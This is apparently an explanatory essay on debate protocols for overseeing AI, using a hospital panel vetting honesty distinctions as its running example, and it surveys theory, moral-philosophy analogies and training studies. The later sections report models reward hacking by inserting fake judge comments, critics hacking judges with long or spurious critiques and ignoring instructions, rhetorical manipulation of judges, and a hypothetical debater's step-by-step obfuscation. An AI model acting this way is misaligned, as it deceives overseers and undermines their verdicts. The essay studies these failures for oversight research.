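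An estimator's error about a claim is at most ρ times its largest error about any subclaim. If a claim requires all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If it requires only a majority to be true, and two thirds of them are, ρ is about 4. An estimator that is completely wrong about such a claim must be wrong by at least 0.25 about some subclaim.

The rising stakes compensate for the shrinking errors, so an honest prover earns more than a dishonest one whichever round exposes the estimator's error. But this advantage falls to roughly 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> of the highest stakes after *d* splits. With three splits, that is 1/64 if ρ is 4 and 1/1,000 if ρ is 10, so training on less stable arguments needs many more debates.

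If an argument isn't stable, an honest prover may earn no more than a dishonest one, even when both AIs know that the honest prover's answer is right. A dishonest prover still can't profit, so unstable arguments make the protocol less useful but not less safe. Developers can tell from the prover's average earnings whether training has worked. In the hospital's case, the protocol might reject a sound but unstable argument for Distinction A, though instability alone would not lead it to accept B.

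Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one wrong step can invalidate them, while scientific conclusions may be more stable if they rest on many studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in proof-checking software and use prover-estimator debate for the other subclaims.

A prover can also make an argument more stable by supporting each subclaim with several pieces of evidence and accepting the subclaim if most of them support it. The pieces must be independent, but the protocol doesn't check that they are. For example, five nurses might confirm that a patient asked not to hear her prognosis because all five read the same mistaken note. Without independence, the safety guarantee also fails, so a wrong answer can win.

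### Checking subclaims at random

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second calculates ρ from how the subclaims combine. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that affect the result more, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge it.

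The second debater needs to understand how the argument fits together, but doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. If the original claim is false, each random choice has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. A debate with *d* splits therefore catches a dishonest debater with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

Suppose a claim depends on a majority of 99 subclaims, each of which depends on a majority of 99 more, and each of those on a majority of another 99. Checking every subclaim at the lowest level would take 970,299 human judgements. If ρ is 4 at every split, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 190 debates, each needing one human judgement, would catch it 95 per cent of the time.

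Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, which makes training harder.

The protocol still assumes that an honest debater can find a split with a low ρ and answer every subclaim in it. It also doesn't help with some obfuscated arguments. In the argument that the Moon is made of cheese, for example, each claim splits into two that must both be true, so ρ is only 2. After ten splits, a debate would find the false claim about once in 1,024 tries, no better than guessing.

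Li and colleagues prove that a protocol needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> answers to find the flaw reliably if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Doing better would require a further assumption about human judgement. In other areas of complexity theory, researchers have obtained stronger protocols by examining the program that gives the verdicts, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could examine human judgement this way.

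### Debaters who must learn how the judge decides

These proofs describe how debaters should argue when they know the judge's standards, but during training debaters have to learn those standards from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this learning as a separate problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They argue that an AI's advantage over people probably comes more from what it has learned than from computing power, so a theory of debate should explain how debaters learn.

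In their model, the debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions. One debater proposes an answer, both argue, and the judge gives a verdict on the debate. The debaters never learn the true answer. They know which judges are possible but not which one they have. The researchers count how often the proposed answer is wrong.

For some problems of this kind, competing debaters never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating opponent still raises objections, but it chooses them to help the judge reach the right conclusion. This result shows that a protocol can reward honesty and still be a poor way to teach it. It doesn't show that competition usually fails, because the proof only establishes that such problems exist.

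Wrong verdicts can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the correct label after each prediction, *k* wrong labels add about *k* mistakes plus some smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues show that in debate, *k* wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*, where *d* is the number the debaters would make with a perfect judge. If *d* is 10 and a panel misjudges 20 debates, the number of unavoidable mistakes can be proportional to 200 rather than 20. This result holds for some problems, not necessarily typical ones. It is still a serious concern for a hospital whose panel misjudges even a few debates about honesty, because nobody can look up which verdicts were wrong.

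### What happened when researchers trained models

To train their 1-billion-parameter models, Guan and Hou turned each question from QuALITY, the short-story dataset, into a claim that a particular answer was correct. Larger models, instead of a person, judged the final subclaims several times, and the majority verdict decided the outcome.

The researchers updated the estimator every training round to improve its Brier score, using the larger models' judgements as the correct answers. They updated the prover every fifth round, rewarding it for finding subclaims where the estimator's probability was wrong and for splits that led to the right answer. The estimator got more updates because the theory assumes it adapts to the prover.

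Neither model improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent, and its Brier score fluctuated with no clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou got similar results when they repeated the training with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days.

They conclude that the rewards that favour honesty in theory did not produce it in training. Their measurements are better evidence of uninformative play than of a prover exploiting the estimator. The trained prover's outputs had hardly changed from the original model's, so there is little sign that it learned to exploit anything. In one debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50 per cent throughout.

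That debate shows a practical difficulty with the proofs, which assume that a fixed rule determines the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. When a model writes subclaims in ordinary English, nothing guarantees that such a rule exists, and even perfect probabilities for irrelevant subclaims would be useless.

Guan and Hou also departed from the theory by training the estimator directly on the larger models' answers. In the original game, the estimator loses what the prover gains. They kept the debates short to save computing power, which left little room for obfuscation, and they did not measure obfuscation. They say the results don't refute prover-estimator debate. For future trials, they recommend first checking that the final judgements are consistent, then training the estimator by itself, and testing hidden flaws only once both models can play the game.

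### Resolving the disagreement together

The protocols so far are meant to protect an honest debater from a dishonest one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest with a procedure that borrows from human mediation. Two AIs begin with different answers to a question. In each turn, both look for the *crux*, the disputed premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's and explains why. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker judge reads the discussion and chooses an answer.

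Jiang and colleagues compared disagreement resolution with debate, in which each AI had to defend its first answer throughout, on three sets of expert-level questions (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam). Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2 per cent after debate. The gain reached 27.5 points in some conditions.

The researchers used only questions on which the AIs disagreed and at least one of them was right. Choosing between the two answers at random would be right half the time, so debate seems to have given these judges no useful help. The result is therefore worse for debate between experts whom the judge can't follow than the 13-point gap alone suggests, but it also means that debate was an easy baseline to beat.

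Much of the improvement can come from the AIs reaching agreement before the judge has to decide. Suppose they agree on the right answer in 50 per cent of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20 per cent, and disagree in 30 per cent. A judge who always accepts their agreement and is right in 60 per cent of the remaining cases will be right 68 per cent of the time overall, compared with 60 per cent if she decided every case herself with the same skill. The gain comes from the AIs' ability, and Jiang and colleagues conclude from their analysis that the judge's ability matters little when the AIs usually agree.

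The paper calls agreement on a wrong answer an *agreement trap*. Two AIs trained on the same hospital labels could easily agree on a wrong answer about Distinction B, and the panel would then hear no objection to it. The paper also assumes that both AIs follow their instructions and reason reliably, and says a dishonest AI could defeat both disagreement resolution and debate. Obfuscated arguments are a tactic for dishonest debaters, so disagreement resolution avoids them only when neither AI is trying to use them.

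### What the guarantees assume

A hospital could rely on any of these results only if the dispute meets several conditions. Failing some of these conditions only causes good answers to lose, while failing others allows bad answers to win.

| Assumption | Where it applies | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters can write out every step in a form that people can judge. | Doubly-efficient debate | The debate is too long to run. |
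| People agree on how the answers to the parts determine the answer to the whole. | Prover-estimator debate and random checks | The debaters settle the parts, but the original question stays open. |
| People judge the smallest parts correctly. | All the protocols that end with a human check | Debaters learn to defend the judges' mistakes. |
| An honest debater can answer every subclaim it uses. | Prover-estimator debate and random checks | A right answer can lose. |
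| The argument is stable, which arguments about values may not be. | Prover-estimator debate and random checks | A right answer can lose, or finding a lie takes too many debates. |
| The pieces of evidence are independent. | Arguments that rely on voting for their stability | A wrong answer can win. |
| Training produces an estimator that responds well to the prover. | Prover-estimator debate | A wrong answer can win. |
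| Both AIs are trying to find the right answer, and at least one starts with it. | Disagreement resolution | The AIs can agree on a wrong answer, and the judge will probably accept it. |

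## Arguments about values in which no one can find the faulty step

Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments in debates about physics, but nobody seems to have looked for them systematically in debates about values. The closest known cases are *spectrum arguments*, which moral philosophers have discussed since the 1980s. Each step of a spectrum argument seems right and the conclusion seems wrong, but philosophers disagree about which step is faulty. The comparison with AI debate is an analogy rather than a finding from either field, and it doesn't hold in every respect.

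### Parfit's route to the Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known spectrum argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It begins with ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. Pummer's *Sorites on What Matters* sets out its three premises. To illustrate them with invented numbers, suppose that quality of life runs from 100 (very high) to 1 (barely worth living).

1. *Finite Spectrum.* A finite series of slight drops leads from a very high quality of life to a very low one. On this scale it takes 99 drops of one point each.
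2. *Tradeoffs.* For any population, some larger population with a slightly lower quality of life would be better. Suppose that ten times as many people is always enough.
3. *Transitivity.* When one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is also better than the third.

By the second premise, 100 billion people at level 99 would be better than ten billion at level 100, and a trillion at level 98 would be better still. After 99 steps there are 10<sup>109</sup> people whose lives are barely worth living. By the third premise, this population is better than the original ten billion. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

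Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels built similar sequences of pains. One begins with torture and ends with something like a mosquito bite. Each pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts so much longer that it seems worse. If "worse than" is transitive, a mosquito bite that lasts long enough is worse than torture.

Temkin and Rachels respond by doubting transitivity. Temkin thinks philosophers must then rethink their understanding of the good, and admits that the way forward is "murky, at best". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) replies with sequences that mix good and bad experiences. Anyone who gives up transitivity in these cases has to say that something good is worse than something that isn't good. Nebel considers that impossible and rejects the spectrum arguments instead.

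Some philosophers deny that a series of slight drops could ever reach the bottom. Others deny that extra people with good lives make the world better in any respect, so they reject every step of Parfit's argument, but this doesn't answer the argument about pains.

Someone who keeps transitivity and rejects only some of the steps must instead accept that, somewhere in the series, a drop of one point matters so much that no number of extra people could make up for it. Pummer calls this *hypersensitivity* and compares it to deserving hell instead of heaven for saying one more mild obscenity.

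Suppose a debater defended the Repugnant Conclusion under rules that narrow a dispute to one step. The opponent might pick the drop from level 58 to level 57. The judge would compare one group of people with a group ten times as large whose members are very slightly worse off, and would probably approve the step. The opponent could dispute transitivity instead, but the judge would have to settle a question that divides the experts. The rule for combining the steps is in dispute in a spectrum argument, whereas in the prime-number example both debaters accepted that the counts for two halves of a range add up to the total.

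The analogy is weaker in two respects. The error in an obfuscated argument is hard to find because the argument is too long to search, whereas anyone can read Parfit's argument in a few minutes, so more computing power wouldn't obviously help. Both debaters also know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is wrong, but some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Heaps and honest replies

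Spectrum arguments resemble the *sorites*, an ancient puzzle. In it, ten billion grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain is a heap. If spectrum arguments were just versions of this puzzle, a judge could dismiss them without much worry.

Parfit replied that a sorites relies on steps that make no difference, while each step of his argument is supposed to make things better. Pummer doubts that this is enough to distinguish the two, because one can rewrite Parfit's argument with a sorites-like premise. The premise would be that if some population at one level is better than the original ten billion, then so is some larger population one step lower.

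Pummer looks for the difference in the subject matter. Once we know how many grains there are and how they are arranged, "heap" and "not a heap" are just two descriptions of the same pile, so we can draw the line wherever we like. But "better" and "not better" describe two different ways things could be, so drawing an arbitrary line does not solve the puzzle.

Where to draw the line around "dishonest" seems to be only partly a matter of choice. A hospital that needs to sort transcripts for an audit can pick an arbitrary line, just as the law sets a voting age. But it couldn't use that line to determine whether a particular patient had been wronged.

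A debater could use a series of this kind to get Distinction B accepted. The debater starts with a reply that everyone on the panel calls honest: the main tumour has shrunk by a fifth, the blood counts are the best since spring, and there are three new growths on the liver, the largest two centimetres across. Each rewrite then makes the last part slightly vaguer. "Three new growths on the liver" becomes "new growths on the liver", then "some new spots on the liver", then "some changes in the liver", then "a few other changes on the scan". After forty rewrites, the reply no longer mentions the growths.

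Every version is true, and the debater claims that making a phrase slightly vaguer never makes an honest reply dishonest. The opponent has to dispute one rewrite, so the panel compares two nearly identical sentences. If a debater must point to the flaw or lose, the panel calls the final reply honest, as B does, and has then *wrongly accepted* a distinction.

An opponent of Distinction A could get it *wrongly rejected* in a similar way. Suppose a patient asked yesterday not to hear survival estimates. Under A, the assistant can leave them out today without being dishonest. The opponent argues that one more day can't cancel a request, so leaving them out tomorrow isn't dishonest either. After about 3,650 such steps, A implies that it isn't dishonest for a doctor to withhold a woman's prognosis because of a remark she made ten years ago. The panel finds this outrageous and rejects A, because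 its defender can't name the day the request lapsed.

In both series, the panel can judge the two ends more easily than the steps between them. It can say that the full reply is honest and the last one isn't, and that yesterday's request counts and one from ten years ago doesn't. It would then reject B and keep A without having found a faulty step in either series. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* makes the related argument that spectrum arguments pose less of a challenge to transitivity because the available answers to the question of which outcome in the whole sequence is best don't depend on accepting or rejecting it.

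### Small doubts in long chains

A judge has a further reason to distrust a long series, which is that small doubts add up. If an argument has *n* steps that must all be true, and each is independently 99 per cent likely, the chance that all of them hold is

$$0.99^{n}, \qquad 0.99^{40} \approx 0.67, \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If a judge is 99 per cent sure of each step, the chance that every step is right falls just below half at 69 steps. To be 90 per cent sure of a forty-step argument, the judge would have to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each step, and few people can distinguish 99.7 per cent confidence from 99 per cent when judging whether a phrase is misleading. These figures measure only the support this argument gives the conclusion, which may also have other support.

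The steps may not be independent, which can raise or lower the chance that they all hold. If all forty would fail together, as they might if they rest on one mistaken principle, that chance stays at 99 per cent. If at most one of them can fail, it falls to 60 per cent.

A judge may even be certain that a conclusion is false while finding every step highly credible. Suppose she accepts transitivity, rejects the Repugnant Conclusion, and thinks that exactly one of Parfit's 99 comparisons fails. If she has no idea which, she should be about 99 per cent confident in each. So when an opponent asks which step she doubts, she can consistently answer that she hardly doubts any of them.

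### Rejecting a conclusion without finding the error

The philosopher G. E. Moore defended a reply of this kind. To answer people who doubted that an external world exists, he held up his hands and argued that because his two hands exist, an external world does too. He also rejected a sceptical argument of Bertrand Russell's without explaining which assumption was wrong, saying he was more certain that he was holding a pencil than that any of Russell's assumptions was true.

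*Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* (McPherson, 2009) gives the general form of a Moorean argument: if the surprising view is true, some ordinary belief is false, but that belief is true, so the surprising view is false. The philosopher Thomas Kelly has argued on similar grounds that the sceptic cannot win. Kelly also defends keeping a judgement about a particular case when it conflicts with a general principle. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes this position.

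The panel can use Moore's response against the forty rewrites, because it is more certain that the final reply was dishonest than that all forty were harmless.

But a panel can always give this reply. Adopting a value distinction usually means giving up some old labels, so a panel that always trusted its labels over an argument would reject A as well as B, and the debates would make no difference.

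McPherson helps to separate good uses of the reply from bad ones. He points out that confidence alone can't justify the reply, because wishful thinking often makes people confident. Confidence is useful only as a sign that someone has good evidence, and he checks it against other signs, such as whether ordinary people agree, how much else they would have to stop believing, whether the surprising view conflicts with trusted ways of finding things out, and whether something other than evidence could explain the ordinary belief.

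By these standards "I have hands" does extremely well. People are also very confident that torturing innocent children just for fun is wrong, but McPherson thinks moral beliefs in general are weaker. People disagree about them far more, and many credible explanations would undermine them. For example, disgust can affect moral judgements, and a union leader may change his views after a promotion to management. McPherson also notes that the reply plainly fails against physics. Feeling how solid a brick is gives a person no good reason to deny that it is mostly empty space.

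He was discussing the view that nothing is right or wrong, which is far more radical than anything an AI would propose to a hospital. The panel could still apply his checks to its own labels, and the checks support the label that B contradicts. Patients and clinicians would probably agree that the reply about the tumour was dishonest, and accepting B would force the panel to revise many other judgements, including the one about the nurse and the blood thinner. Self-interest can't easily explain the label, since clinicians would find B convenient.

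The label that A contradicts does worse. A nurse may have hesitated over it, and some patients would disagree with it. It also has a plausible explanation that doesn't require it to be right. Clinicians who learned "always tell the patient" as a reaction against overbearing doctors may apply the rule out of habit, even when the patient has asked for silence. If they gave up this label, most of their other judgements would stay the same.

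The reply also doesn't have to be all or nothing. Let *p* be the panel's confidence in its label before the debate, and let *a* be the chance it would give to every step of the argument being true if it ignored the label. If the label and the argument are independent pieces of evidence and can't both be right, the panel's confidence in the label should afterwards be

$$\frac{p\,(1-a)}{1-p\,a}.$$

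Suppose the panel was 95 per cent sure that the reply about the tumour was dishonest, and it finds each of B's forty steps 99 per cent likely. Then *a* is 0.67, and the panel should still be 86 per cent sure of its label. If it found each step 99.9 per cent likely, its confidence should fall to 43 per cent. Now suppose the panel was only 60 per cent sure that the first patient's exchange was dishonest, and it finds each of the five steps in the case for A 95 per cent likely. Its confidence in that label should fall to 25 per cent.

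These are invented figures, and the formula can't correct a panel that overrates its own labels.

### How arguments about values differ

In the physics trials, the judges knew much less about the subject than the debaters did. A hospital panel is in a better position because much of what people know about honesty probably comes from judging many cases rather than from deriving conclusions, and the panel has judged many cases itself. A nurse with twenty years on a ward may recognise an evasive answer at once without being able to say what rule it breaks.

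This knowledge is hard to put into a long argument, so an honest debater may be unable to explain why a derivation has gone wrong. But the debater can describe a case that the panel can respond to directly. An AI that had learned about energy and forces from thousands of problems couldn't do this for a judge who had never studied physics.

A second difference makes debate harder. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post objected that most bad arguments don't depend on a hidden mistake. People argue most about questions on which they hold opposing worldviews, and each worldview is nearly consistent, so other beliefs support the ones that look wrong from outside. The reader's example was an atheist who objects that God would have to be even more complex than the life he is supposed to explain. A Christian, who has a different idea of simplicity, can answer that God is perfectly simple. The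 two will never agree by checking each other's steps. Another reader replied that the Christian could say the same about the atheist.

The two nurses could end up like this, since one starts her reflection from patients' wishes and the other from hospitals that hid their mistakes. A debate about A would soon narrow to whether a patient's request can make silence honest, and each nurse would answer from her own starting point. Both can point to the step they disagree about, and nobody has hidden a faulty step from them. A judge who picks a winner may only be reporting which outlook she shares.

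Shifting meanings cause trouble in both physics and ethics, but value words can shift very gradually. Cross-examination works when a debater changes a word's meaning from one step to the next. In the forty rewrites, "leaving something out" first means that the reply omits the size of a growth and finally means that it omits the answer to the patient's question, but no single rewrite makes that change. At every step, a saved copy of the debater could truthfully say that it meant the same as it had a moment earlier. The opponent would do better to ask the copies from the first and last steps what they meant and compare their answers.

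### Defending a distinction with a few cases

Many distinctions don't need a long argument. Suppose two patients have the same cancer, the same scan and the same expected survival, and the assistant answers all their other questions but doesn't mention survival. One had asked not to be told. The other had made no request, and his doctor decided to keep the figure from him. If the panel thinks only the second patient was treated dishonestly, it has accepted the core of A.

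The panel can check this argument completely because it is a paragraph long, the two cases differ in one respect, and the evidence is the panel's own judgement of each. An opponent who thinks the pair is misleading can answer with another case, such as a patient whose request is three months old, and the panel can check that one too.

Using a few cases also leaves room for some mistakes. Suppose the panel judges three cases, with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. Most of its judgements will be right about 97 per cent of the time. The forty-step argument, with each step 99 per cent likely to be right, had only a 67 per cent chance of being right at every step.

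The same comparison shows up in ρ, the measure from prover-estimator debate that is lower for more stable arguments. Suppose five cases all really favour A and the panel goes by the majority. It must misjudge at least three to get the wrong answer, so ρ is 5/3. B's defence works only if all forty rewrites are harmless, so its ρ is 40. A debater can't lower this by repeatedly halving the series. Each split has a ρ of 2, but it takes six splits to get down to single rewrites, and their ρ values multiply to 64.

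Brown-Cohen and colleagues have arguments like the forty rewrites in mind when they say that people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise claims.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) leaves open how often debaters can find stable arguments in practice. In a comment on their post, Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in her physics trials might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, proposed testing this with questions about whether a textbook proves one theorem using another. The debaters would see the proof but the judge wouldn't, so they would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence would look like there, and the same doubt applies to arguments about values.

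For instance, five cases about honesty may not be independent. If each features a frightened patient and a cold doctor, the panel could decide all five out of sympathy. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who receives three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. An opponent could help by changing the sympathetic details and asking the panel to judge the cases again.

How the AI states its distinction also matters. If A means that silence at a patient's request is never dishonest, every case has to support it, and ρ rises with the number of cases. If A is a default that allows exceptions, such as an outdated request, support from a majority of cases may be enough. B allows no exceptions, because it treats every reply that contains no false statement as honest. One case that the panel judges with confidence, like the nurse and the blood thinner, therefore refutes B, however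 long its defence is and wherever the mistake in that defence may be.

Debate could therefore probably vet distinctions like A and B, which depend on a feature that debaters can add to a case or remove from it while the panel watches what changes. It is a poor way to vet distinctions that people can reach only through a long series of comparisons. Suppose an AI that schedules pain relief proposes that enough mild headaches matter more than one night of agony. The panel has no reliable sense of how bad a million headaches are in total, and any intermediate cases would form one of Temkin's sequences. In disputes between whole outlooks, like the one between the two nurses, a debate could reveal where the outlooks diverge, but the verdict would depend on who was judging.

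A hospital could leave distinctions of these last two kinds undecided. Its old labels would then stay in force by default, so it should record which proposals it rejected on their merits and which it set aside only because nobody could check the argument.

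## Whether judges recognise a flaw when it is shown to them

An opponent can find the fault in Distinction B and describe it clearly but still lose the debate. The panel might hear how the assistant hid the patient's refusal from the nurse, then side with B's defender because the defender's case was longer and sounded more professional. The panel could also make the opposite mistake and reject Distinction A because the opponent made a trivial fault sound fatal. The third premise covers only the first mistake, but a hospital needs to guard against both.

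### Rhetoric in debates about detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether the way a debater presents its case can change people's verdicts. They used detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each AI spoke three times, to set the scene, make its accusation and answer the other side. The debaters could interpret the story's evidence differently but could not invent any. The judges read only the debate.

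The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and final speech to include one of four manipulations: the placement of information, fallacies that are easy to overlook, technical-sounding language, or length. Each manipulation appeared equally often on the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. Four stories, four manipulations, two sides and two versions of each made 64 debates, and one unaltered debate per story brought the total to 68.

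Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the real culprit. The first speaker won 67 per cent of debates when it used a manipulation and 50 per cent when its opponent did. On average, manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points from the midpoint of those two rates, towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

Suppose that only the AIs defending conceptual errors used such manipulations. A judge who would otherwise correctly judge 70 per cent of distinctions would then correctly judge 61 per cent of the errors. If the AI proposed 50 errors and 50 refinements, she would approve 19 errors instead of 15, and the share of errors among the distinctions she approved would rise from 30 to 36 per cent.

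The study doesn't show which manipulations work. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so they differed in substance as well as style.

Liu and colleagues also selected the manipulated debates for their effect. They showed each one to six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the manipulated side and none changed the other way. They rewrote any that failed until they passed. A debater's first attempt at manipulation might therefore work less well. But training an AI to win debates would apply a similar selection, since it reinforces whatever persuades the judge. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats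 the verdicts as independent even though they all concern the same four stories.

The main limitation for the third premise is that the opponent never answered the manipulation. The researchers kept its speeches unchanged from the unaltered debate, so it had no chance to name the fallacy or explain the jargon. The experiment therefore shows that people can be swayed by flaws that nobody points out, but it didn't test whether they would recognise those flaws if the opponent pointed them out.

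There is slight evidence that judges might recognise a flaw when it is shown to them. After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed a bias and on which side. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. An opponent who exposed the manipulation might therefore remove much of its effect. However, the gap may also arise because people who have already decided against a debater are more willing to call it biased. Only 30 per cent of participants identified the right side, and 11 per cent identified the type of manipulation.

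Judges also can't tell who is right just by noticing a manipulation. In half of the manipulated debates, the side using manipulation was accusing the real culprit, so a judge who rejected it for its style got the answer wrong. Similarly, a panel that caught A's defender hiding behind jargon would have good reason to discount the jargon, but no new reason to reject A.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Each order covered two of the four stories, so overall the judges did little better than guessing. Speaking first may have helped, but the order never changed within a story, and with so few stories, the suspects accused first may just have looked guiltier.

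### Debaters trained to win

Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use manipulations, but judge hacking can also develop during training without such an instruction. In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model to play both a proposer, which solved competition mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged eight times per debate whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

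For comparison, they trained a proposer on the judge's verdicts with no critic. This is the case in which ratings kept rising after accuracy had started to fall. The proposer learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and was doing so in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to accept claims the proposer had not justified.

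With a critic, the proposer didn't develop these habits. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of what the developers lost by relying on the judge. A gain of two points is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

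But now the critic hacked the judge by writing long critiques, which won it almost every debate in early runs with no limit on critique length. The researchers had to cap critiques at between 50 and 150 words, and they think debate training leads to judge hacking by default without some such restriction. Even under the cap, the critic rarely conceded by the end of training, whether it was told to confirm correct solutions or to attack them, because the reward for winning outweighed the instructions.

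In a blog post with the same title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth. The critic may lie, because developers discard it after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. The team admits that the critic's capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws fell short of this ideal.

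This reasoning doesn't apply to the hospital, because if a critic tricks the panel into rejecting A, the hospital loses a refinement no matter how good the proposer has become.

Debate training can improve an AI's proposals without improving the judge's verdicts. The DeepMind paper describes a concurrent study in which Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to debate mathematics problems before a weaker model judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the exploitation got worse over training. The DeepMind researchers point out that the problems were easier, and that the model could already solve most of them before Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. Still, measuring only the accuracy of the solutions would not have revealed that the critic was exploiting the judge.

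One of the DeepMind experiments comes close to testing the third premise by itself. The researchers trained critics using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. So the model could recognise bad solutions but had difficulty getting the judge to agree.

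The researchers suspect that the judge was stubborn or that its verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn from. If noise was the cause, a better explanation of the flaw might have persuaded the judge, but the critic never learned to give one. The critic also had to defend correct solutions, which is harder than only pointing out mistakes.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for judge hacking without training a model. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, then simulated drawing up to 20 of them and keeping the one the judge rated highest. This best-of-N method imitates training because it favours whatever the judge rewards. With a critic, the aim is to find the solution that holds up best against the strongest critique:

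$$\max_{a}\,\min_{c}\; J(a,c),$$

where *a* is a solution, *c* is a critique, and *J* is the judge's rating after reading both. The team used 28 questions from programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. The judges were weaker, freely available models that had to answer at once without reasoning.

On the programming questions, when solutions were selected by the judge's rating alone, their accuracy fell as their ratings rose. Adding a critic prevented this. Letting the proposer reply to the critic raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of typical ones made no significant difference overall.

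That last result seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiments, in which critics that were not trained alongside the proposer did not help. This may be because picking the best of 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than a full training run, which gives the proposer time to learn what a fixed critic misses. The Arcadia researchers also caution that their questions may have been too easy for better critiques to matter.

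The critics in the study wrote without private reasoning, so they often announced several flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. The researchers note that the judge had reason to distrust them by then. A hospital could easily repeat this problem. An opponent of B that began with weak objections could lose the panel's trust before it mentioned the nurse, so it should have time to reason privately before it speaks.

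All these training and selection experiments used model judges and questions with checkable answers. People are unlikely to mistake a debater's comment for their own verdict, but an example about a frightened patient may affect them more than it affects a model. The DeepMind researchers also warn that in subjective areas, model judges may be much worse at telling plausible arguments from sound ones.

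### Whether an equally skilled opponent cancels persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

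AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. After further coaching, including practice against the AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. AI beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, it persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the fundraisers did.

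The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and the groups of persuaders that made more claims persuaded more.

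Each conversation had only one persuader. In a debate between two copies of the same AI, both can write equally fast, so neither should gain an advantage by writing more. This supports Irving and colleagues' suggestion to use the same network for both sides.

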